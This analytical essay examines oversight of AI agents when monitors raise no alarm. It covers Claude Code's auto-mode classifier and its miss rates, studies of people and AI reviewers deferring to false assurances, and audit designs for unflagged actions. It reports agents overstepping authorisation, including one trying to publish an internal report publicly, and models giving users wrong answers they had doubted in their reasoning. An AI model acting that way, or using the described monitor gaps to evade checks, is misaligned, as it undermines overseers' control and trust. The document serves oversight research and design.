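If she catches 40% of unmarked cancers when she cannot tell processed scans from unprocessed ones, she will find about eight of the 19. If the messages lead her to search the unprocessed scans carefully and catch 80% of their cancers, she will find about ten there, even if she finds hardly any on the scans marked "clear". But if the software processes every scan, the message gives her no new information. The software misses nine cancers, of which she would find about four at her usual 40%. If the messages lowered her rate to 10%, she would find about one.

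Patterson and Kunar's experiments resemble the second case. Their monitor gave a verdict on every image, so a message could only change how people responded to a verdict they already had. The "TRUE" stamps resemble the first case, because fact-checkers had skipped a quarter of the headlines and the stamps showed which ones they had skipped.

The gain in the first case also requires the radiologist to notice a missing message, which is itself a silence. A "not checked" label on the scan would be harder to overlook, but software that has failed completely cannot display one, so a separate device would have to detect the failure.

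A message could also be narrower than "clear", stating for example that the monitor had checked only for explosives. That would tell people what the monitor had looked for and might discourage them from treating the result as a verdict on the whole case. None of these experiments compared such a message with a plain "clear".

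## People overseeing AI agents when the checks raise no alarm

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands to finish one task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the person who set the task approve actions herself or leave that to a monitor. In manual mode, it asks her before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a separate AI model called the classifier checks actions instead, and when it blocks one, the agent usually tries another way without waiting for her. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most personal and team subscriptions started in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so many developers now use a monitor that is silent nearly all the time.

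### What auto mode checks

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, each action goes through a fixed sequence. First, rules the user wrote in advance allow some actions and forbid others. Then, with a few exceptions, actions that only read files and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without a check. Nearly everything else, mostly operating system commands and requests to other machines, goes to the classifier. Edits to project files are exempt, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because developers can review them later through version control, the software that records every change to the code.

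The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, decides whether to allow or block an action. If it would block the action, a second stage reviews the action using written reasoning and may allow it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

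| What happens | What the person gets |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file or edits one in the project folder, and no check takes place | No alarm |
| The classifier checks a command and allows it | No alarm |
| The classifier blocks a command | A notification, while the agent tries another way |
| The classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session | A request to decide |
| The classifier gives no verdict | No notification in some cases, but the command does not run |

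When a check blocks an action, the agent is usually told why and looks for a safer route. The person can open a list of recent blocks and approve one, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the agent continues even after it reaches the limit for repeated blocks. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight therefore receives no alarms or all-clears during the run.

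When an action goes ahead without an alarm, the classifier may have passed it or may never have checked it. The screen shows that auto mode is on, but not whether the classifier checked a particular action. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so this kind of failure does not let actions through silently. At Detroit, by contrast, the take-off warning had lost power and the aircraft could still take off.

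Developers usually still review the finished code, so some human scrutiny can continue when a monitor raises no alarm. But *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of how developers work with coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code. Anthropic describes an agent in its own offices that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the upload. If the classifier had missed the attempt, a developer could have read every line of code without learning that the report was public.

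### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real, dangerous actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed nine of the dangerous ones (17%). With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier's miss rate could also be higher for dangerous actions that nobody notices, which matter most here. The sample excludes them because all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Unclear permission is a wider problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against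 AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, automated permission systems missed some cases in which agents overstepped.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so 17% of its alarms would be right. About one in 5,900 of its all-clears would be wrong. A developer who read every allowed command, at ten seconds each, would need about 16 hours to find one dangerous command, even if she recognised it at once. Few people would do that for an ordinary project, though it might be worth it where one bad command could delete a company's customer records.

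Anthropic calls the move to the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Few users seem to check every action carefully. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

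Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. If hasty testers reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, part of the testers' drop reflects a change in who was answering rather than fatigue.

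Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Commands that were hard for the classifier were evidently hard for people too, as with the difficult cancers in Strigini and colleagues' example. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

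The testers all answered prompts and none worked with a silent monitor, so these results are not evidence that people trust a silent monitor too much. A prompt that appears for nearly every command is a very weak alarm. If manual mode prompted for every dangerous action and half the harmless ones, a prompt would only double the odds of danger. A block by the classifier, at the published error rates, multiplies those odds by about 200. People who click through the prompts have seen too many of them for harmless commands, much as in the cry-wolf effect. The dangerous command was also rare, and people tend to miss rare targets.

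The study provides a baseline for measuring the effect of all-clears. Without a monitor's verdict, the testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier would have passed, so knowing that it had cleared them could have prevented at most six refusals. People who review prompts this way apply so little scrutiny that an all-clear could hardly reduce it. An all-clear could prevent many more refusals by a careful reviewer who would otherwise have refused half of the 116, but the study cannot show how she would respond.

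Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain a change to the product, which is a reason to look closely at what it chose to compare. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers on real projects might catch more. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real ones are dangerous only because the user did not authorise them.

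Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker still. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for. Users mostly chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also depend on what the safety system tends to flag in each mode.

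### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a single command does, and a rejection may mean only that they want a different design. Developers with strong views about how a program should work may still approve repeated commands out of habit, such as those that list the contents of a folder.

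A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For users who work this way, auto mode adds a monitor where there was hardly any check before, so it makes sense to compare it with no review at all. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against interpreting these decisions as signs of trust. People may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure.

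Paying attention to the prompt would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show its contents. To judge the request, the user would have to open the file, which takes far longer than clicking a button.

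*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from answering prompts to watching the work as a whole, which would be a change in how they oversee the agent and not simply a loss of interest. The data do not show whether they interrupt when it matters.

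*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews in which 400 people assessed changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Neither looser standards overall nor easier changes can readily explain the rise in approvals, because approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period and the agents' changes did not get smaller.

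The study's explanation is that reviewers got used to approving under a growing workload. But reviewers may also have learned which agents' changes need little comment, and the agents may have produced better code as people learned to instruct them. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to count the defects that reviewers let through at each stage.

Sending people more cases to review can make oversight worse if the prompts wear them out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less accurate with each extra case. In the model, safety is highest when the monitor refers only some risky actions to the reviewer, because referring all of them leaves too little attention for the worst ones. This result comes from an assumed reviewer, not from measurements of real ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue from earlier research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the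 Loop* (2026) that oversight also gets worse over time, because people who supervise agents lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

### Programmers whose checks passed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an all-clear. In this experiment, 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Before submitting each task, they had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

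In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks did not detect. One of these programs was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could discover this by reading the code, or by trying a charge followed by an equal refund and seeing that the total was not zero.

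Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a known result. Their behavior in the other 43 cases makes it harder to explain why those defects were left unfixed by simple trust in the checks.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Looked further, but without testing any particular requirement | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the defect did not affect | 5 |
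| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it correctly | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the required checks, so a pass seldom ended the search outright. Many of the searches were too vague to find anything. For example, participants ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its own code. Five people produced the evidence but overlooked it, much as radiologists can look straight at a tumour without seeing it.

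Participants were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they had not. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, although some of the time on successful tasks must have gone on the repair. More skilled programmers fixed more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

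Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that worked without the automatic checks, so their experiment cannot show how many of the 43 defects participants would have fixed if no pass had reassured them. Without the checks, participants might have tested the refunds, or run the same supplied example and been just as satisfied. The number of silent defects fixed ranged from one out of 12 in one task to nine out of 12 in another, which suggests that much depended on how hard the defect was to find.

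The contrast with visible failures does not provide the missing evidence either, because participants could not hand over code that failed the checks. They had to deal with a visible defect whether or not they would have noticed it themselves. The researchers would have had to let people ignore the warning to compare it fairly with silence.

### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a return of scrutiny that fades after a single success, but they call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

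The size of the drop is also a reason for caution. People fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure had merely made people alert for a while, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. A correct task may have reassured people more than having no recent failure at all, but with six people, it seems more likely that chance exaggerated the drop. However, the difference remained after a correction for task difficulty.

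Detection also improved after the first three tasks, when the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before that feedback and 51% afterwards. They looked further about as often as before, but their tests exposed the defect more often, and they more often understood what they saw. This fits the idea that people trust silence partly because nobody tells them about misses, as in aviation. Practice could also explain the improvement, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap in the questions. Average confidence on these tasks hardly fell after the feedback.

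### Agents that browse and agents that review

People also miss errors when an agent shows them a lot of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could watch the browser and read a log of each step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and the answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in an online basket, though the basket held two.

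The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. In the earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. They seem to have taken an orderly account of the work as an all-clear, even though nobody had checked the answer.

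Some experienced developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found this in interviews with 17 developers, most of them at the researchers' own company. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had been told that passing tests did not guarantee correct code, and they usually looked further. Developers with a deadline and a familiar set of tests may not do so, but interviews cannot show how many defects they miss as a result.

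In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed worried that overreliance on AI leads to shallower review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study of expert developers reviewing code that an AI had already reviewed. The AI's comments drew their attention and led them to find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save time. This resembles the effect of misplaced frames in luggage searches, except that the summary does not mention any fall in the number of serious issues found.

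*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people how noticeable various agent failures would be. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. That may be because people count a failure as experienced only if they noticed it. Someone who didn't notice her agent exceeding its authority would say this had never happened to her.

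### A test of silence alone

None of these studies isolates the effect of a monitor raising no alarm. Anthropic compared people with a classifier. Dissanayake and colleagues compared correct code with two kinds of defective code, and every participant had the automatic checks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the display. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, but its four groups saw different information in the requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three sets of permission rules.

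The missing experiment would be simple. Two groups would oversee the same agent doing the same work, with the same freedom to inspect or stop it. One group would have no monitor, while the other would know that a monitor was running but see only its alarms. The researchers would plant dangerous actions that the monitor missed and compare how many each group caught. A third group could see a "clear" beside each action.

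The planted actions would have to be ones that people can catch. If people caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, an all-clear could do almost no measurable harm. If unaided people caught 39%, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*, researchers would need roughly 170 dangerous actions that the check missed in each group to reliably detect a fall to 25%. They would need more if each person saw several, since one person's answers tend to be alike.

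Such an experiment would measure how people respond when the checks raise no alarm but they can still look for themselves. In the largest systems, people review very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the companies' own reports to estimate how much. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal agents' coding runs went on to further review.

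At that scale, staff do not routinely read the 50 to 100 million transcripts without a flag, regardless of how much they trust the checks. The companies have made relying on the absence of a flag part of their procedure, and most alarms do not reach a person either.

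## AI reviewers that read another tool's assurances and alarms

When a monitor's output does not go straight to a person, another AI model often reads it first. CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews software changes, puts security scanners' verdicts into its AI reviewer's prompt, according to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026). If the AI reviewer accepts a scanner's wrong all-clear, the person who reads the review sees two checks that agree and has little reason to check the code themselves.

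AI reviewers also allow an experiment that is hard to run on people. Researchers can give a language model the same case twice and change only one line of the tool's report. The model starts afresh with each new prompt, whereas a real radiologist couldn't forget her first reading of a scan, as the one in the earlier example had to.

### The same code with true and false notes

Liu and Gao (2026) used this to compare assurances with alarms in *Trusting the Tool*. They took 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source projects. Each pair consisted of a function with a known security flaw and the same function after developers had repaired it. Eleven configurations of AI models from four vendors judged functions vulnerable or safe in 16,572 audits.

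Most prompts included notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, the notes listed which protections were certain to be in place (assurances) and which were missing (alarms). Liu and Gao falsified some of these notes. For flawed functions, they replaced the true alarms about the flaw with assurances that the missing check existed. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, but that line only ended the function. For repaired functions, they replaced the notes about the new check with an alarm that it was missing. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function.

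| Model | Flaws found with true notes | Flaws found with false assurances | Repaired functions cleared with true notes | Repaired functions cleared with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning on | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning on | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with true notes. False alarms made it more accurate. It typically examined the operation named in the alarm, found the check there and cleared the function. The deepseek-v4-pro figures are based on fewer than 30 functions of each kind, and its drop was not statistically significant.

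Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven other models. False assurances significantly lowered four models' detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

### Measuring movement towards a false claim

Accuracy can hide deference, because a false alarm can hardly move a model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

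assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on flawed functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If models followed both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. In the seven new models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06, so false alarms on average moved verdicts away from what the alarms claimed. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% CI +0.10 to +0.24). Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, but they fixed the hypothesis and analysis in writing before running the other seven. No outside body recorded when they did so.

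The asymmetry was positive in six of the seven reviewers. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate. Among the first four reviewers, qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms (45% of answers against 36%), and its detection rate barely fell. But on a new set of functions, false assurances cut its detection rate from 89% to 78%.

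### Was it the assurance or the lost alarm?

On a flawed function, the true notes include a correct alarm. Replacing it with a false assurance both removes the alarm and misleads the reviewer, so some of the damage may come from losing the alarm. True notes about the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about six points over no notes. That gain was not significant and came from a slightly different set of functions, but it suggests that the lost alarm could account for about half of the 11-point drop.

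In another test, Liu and Gao deleted every assurance and left the risky operations listed without comment, and deepseek-chat found no more flaws than it had with the false assurances. Listing an operation without comment seems to have done about as much harm as falsely calling it safe.

The asymmetry probably remains when the baseline is a review without notes, but for a different reason. By the same rough estimate, deepseek-chat was about 17 points better at clearing repaired functions with false alarms than without notes. Most of its asymmetry would then come from false alarms having the opposite of their expected effect. Liu and Gao did not run the seven new models without notes, so nobody can make this calculation for those models.

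### Whether the model checked

The models' written answers are more direct evidence that they treated the two kinds of note differently. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances, by a keyword count that misses some cases. According to two AI annotators, whose labels matched a person's on a small sample, the DeepSeek models disputed 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false assurances.

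False assurances might simply be harder to refute than false alarms, because a model has to establish that no check exists rather than find one that does. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate prompt, to compare every claim with the code.

| Claim | Share the model refuted when asked to check |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True assurance | 2% |
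| True alarm | 45% |

The model refuted the two kinds of false claim about equally often. The bottom two rows strengthen the case, because it also rejected nearly half of the true alarms. On the d′ scale used earlier for people, it scored about 2.8 at telling true assurances from false ones, but only 0.9 at telling true alarms from false ones. So the model could expose false assurances well, but during the audits it mostly did not check them.

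Part of the gap may exist because the model is less able to refute false assurances than false alarms, though. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm on 48 of the repaired functions but every false assurance on only 36 of the flawed ones. A single unrefuted assurance may be enough to hide a flaw. Only one model was tested, and the false assurances were easy to check because they cited a line, so an analyser's real mistakes may be harder to expose.

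Liu and Gao suggest that the models search for the missing check after an alarm but stop searching after an assurance, much as a radiologist can cut a search short after an all-clear. The prompt also told the models that the analysis was exact for the function's own code, which gave them a reason to accept assurances. But the same statement covered the alarms, and the models disputed those anyway.

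### When the tool gives only a verdict

The asymmetry is much less regular when the reviewer gets only a bare verdict such as "safe", without a note about a specific line that it could check against the code. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models 435 flawed functions and their 435 repaired versions, from the same collection that Liu and Gao used. Some prompts stated that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, and others gave no verdict. The prompts without a verdict serve as a control, so compliance and reliance can be calculated as shifts in the cutoff.

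| Model | Flaws found, no verdict | Flaws found after "SAFE" | Flaws found after "VULNERABLE" | Reliance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52% | 28% | 69% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 21% | 49% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA 4 | 91% | 82% | 91% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 20% | 46% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 61% | 89% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 88% | 93% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
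| GPT 5.2 | 90% | 90% | 81% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 85% | 76% | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Four models deferred more to "SAFE" than to "VULNERABLE", and two did the reverse. GPT 5.2 and Mistral went against the verdict, finding fewer flaws when told that the code had one. When the models were told instead that the code had passed or failed its pre-merge checks, Mistral followed the verdict and GPT's answers hardly changed. In five other models, this softer wording cut the effect of the reassuring verdict by 63% on average but left the effect of the alarming one unchanged.

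False alarms rose and fell almost exactly in step with detections, so the verdicts changed how readily the models flagged code but did not help them tell flawed code from sound code. With or without a verdict, only about half of the functions they flagged were flawed, no better than guessing. These models would therefore have good reason to rely on a scanner if it were more accurate than they are.

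Alarms had a much larger effect than all-clears in another experiment. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six models, mostly small and older, on judging whether texts were harmful. Each model gave a verdict and then saw the verdicts of six invented colleagues. When the colleagues disagreed, the models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" only 17% of the time. These figures come from different mixtures of texts and models, and models that already called most texts unsafe contributed little to the 75% figure. The source of the verdict also mattered. When a single, supposedly senior colleague called a harmful text safe, one model changed 99% of its correct verdicts and two changed none.

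Earlier judgements can also stop an AI judge from correcting mistakes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that wrong earlier labels in an industrial classification task blocked 48% of corrections and overturned 10% of correct judgements. They also gave the judges random low scores and presented them as coming from an earlier review. This lowered the judges' own scores least for code review, perhaps because code gives a judge more to check.

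A ceiling effect can make AI reviewers seem more responsive to assurances than to alarms. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models. A firm statement that code was free of a particular flaw significantly reduced detection in five of them. A statement that the flaw was present changed little in most models, but they were already flagging nearly everything.

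### Separate checks and reworded instructions

Liu and Gao first tried to reduce deference by changing how the notes appeared in the audit prompt. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. The first result was probably exaggerated because they had used the same functions to pick the best of four presentations and to score it. Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false assurance.

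A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked each claim against the code, and the audit prompt then listed the refuted claims under a heading that marked them as contradicted by the code. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus rose six points under false assurances and fell five points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

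The 12 points are more than the roughly six that deepseek-chat had lost to false assurances on those pairs, probably because a refuted assurance also works as an alarm. It shows the auditor that a check is missing and where. This would also explain why, in development, displaying the refuted claims gained about 13 points, while silently removing them gained only six.

Instructions to verify may still work in other settings. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from three tools. The models passed on the false content in 68% of cases for web search, 40% for summaries by another AI and 36% for calculations. Instructions to verify reduced these rates for all three tools. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning and stated the right answer there, but still gave the user the wrong one.

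More capable models may not remove the problem. In *When the Tool Decides*, a 2026 study of agents that used a specialised classifier, stronger models adopted the classifier's output more completely. But Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less of the false content from tools, though this didn't hold for every tool.

Checking that an assurance is true does not show whether it covers the danger in question. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash treated a verification tool's verdict as settling the matter, even though the tool did not assess whether events were possible in space.

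### What carries over to people

These experiments make it more plausible that an assurance can lead readers to stop searching even when they could refute it. They also suggest a remedy suited to human reviewers, in which someone else first checks the tool's assurances and reports any that fail.

AI reviewers differ from people in the size of the effect and in their response to false alarms. The medical students in the prescribing experiment obeyed many false alarms, whereas the AI auditors usually identified them as false. This may be because checking took the auditors less effort, since they had the whole function in the prompt while the students had to look the medicine up. The models also had no deadline or fear of blame, and they began each audit with no experience of earlier ones. People change with experience, as the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* did.

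Researchers could use Liu and Gao's materials to test people directly. Programmers could audit the same functions with true notes, false notes or none, and another group could see the operations listed without comment. This would separate the effect of a false assurance from the effects of silence and of a lost alarm, which the experiments on models have only begun to do.

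## Designing an AI monitoring pipeline in which unflagged actions still get checked

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has auto mode's published error rates, as in the earlier example. The monitor misses 17% of the harmful actions, which leaves about 1.7 a day among the 9,952 actions it does not flag. About 40 of its 48 alarms are false.

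If someone audits 100 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day, each day's sample has a less than 2% chance of including a harmful one. The auditor would come across one roughly every two months, and in that time the monitor would miss about 100 harmful actions.

Random audits catch few harmful actions, but they can put an upper bound on how many go unflagged. By the rule used earlier for scans, 3,000 audits that find nothing give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged actions are harmful. At two minutes each, they take 100 hours. This result would be little evidence that the monitor works, because one in 1,000 of all actions is harmful here, so the rate among unflagged actions would be 0.1% even with the monitor off. Showing that the monitor catches at least half of the harmful actions would take about 6,000 clean audits. But even with the monitor working normally, 6,000 unflagged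 actions would contain one harmful action on average, so the audits would probably find at least one.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every harmful action. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) corrects for this when planning how many records of AI tests to check for violations. Showing that fewer than 5% of records contain a violation takes about 75 clean reviews if the reviewer recognises 80% of violations, and about 120 if she recognises half. By the same reasoning, an auditor who recognised half of the harmful actions would need 6,000 clean audits to reach the 0.1% limit. An auditor who recognised only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, would need about 22,000.

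Finding common failures takes far fewer audits than finding rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of these audits would end in failure, running 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding one of the unflagged harmful actions with the same probability would take about 27,000 audits. A company with few auditors may therefore learn more by asking staff to explain agents' changes than by searching logs for rare harm, although people can understand a change and still overlook what is wrong with it.

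### Auditing the actions that could do most harm

Auditors can improve their chances of finding a harmful action by checking the kinds of actions that would do the most damage if missed. Suppose that 500 of the unflagged actions delete data, change permissions or send something outside the company, and that these include 1.2 of the 1.7 harmful ones. Using all 100 audits on these 500 raises the daily chance of finding a harmful action from under 2% to about 21%.

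The company has to decide which actions count. Anthropic graded agents' sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live customer-facing database would score 7, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10. A scale like this works for actions whose effects are obvious from the command, but less well for decisions that look routine, such as how an agent treats incomplete records in an analysis.

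*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick out such decisions for people to verify. One part of the benchmark used real programming sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The model saw the session up to that objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. Organising the record into linked groups of evidence improved most scores, but none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these sessions.

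Software that chooses which actions auditors see is another monitor, and it implicitly clears the actions it leaves out. *Comprehension Audits* recommends choosing some cases at random or in fixed proportions from each part of the organisation. In the example, moving ten of the 100 daily audits to the remaining 9,452 actions would lower the daily chance of finding something by only about two percentage points. Those ten audits would almost never find anything, but they would provide 3,650 checks a year of actions that everyone had assumed were harmless.

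An auditor who checks some unflagged actions at a higher rate than others has to weight each harmful action she finds to estimate how many were missed in total. If she checks one in five consequential actions and one in 1,000 of the rest, a harmful action from the second group counts as about 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but it jumps by about 1,000 each time she finds a harmful action in that group.

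*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to adjust audits automatically. An AI system or a separate checker gives each decision a confidence score. People audit every decision that scores below a threshold and a random share of the others, for example one in 100. An error found in a random check then counts as 100 errors, so the threshold rises sharply and people audit more. An error found in a decision that scored below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape an audit settles near a target the company chooses, even if the confidence scores are poor.

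This takes a long time when errors are rare. With random checks of one decision in 100, the guaranteed margin is at least 100 divided by the number of errors the AI has made. Getting within five percentage points of the target therefore takes at least 2,000 errors, which in the example means 200 days of actions and nearly 20,000 random checks. In the two safety tests that Gibbs and colleagues ran, 21% and 30% of the AI responses were unsafe, so their good results are weak evidence of how the method would perform at a rate of 0.1%.

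A second version, for rare errors, limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions. But the agents in the example would meet a 0.1% limit even without audits or a monitor. Both versions assume that the auditor is always right.

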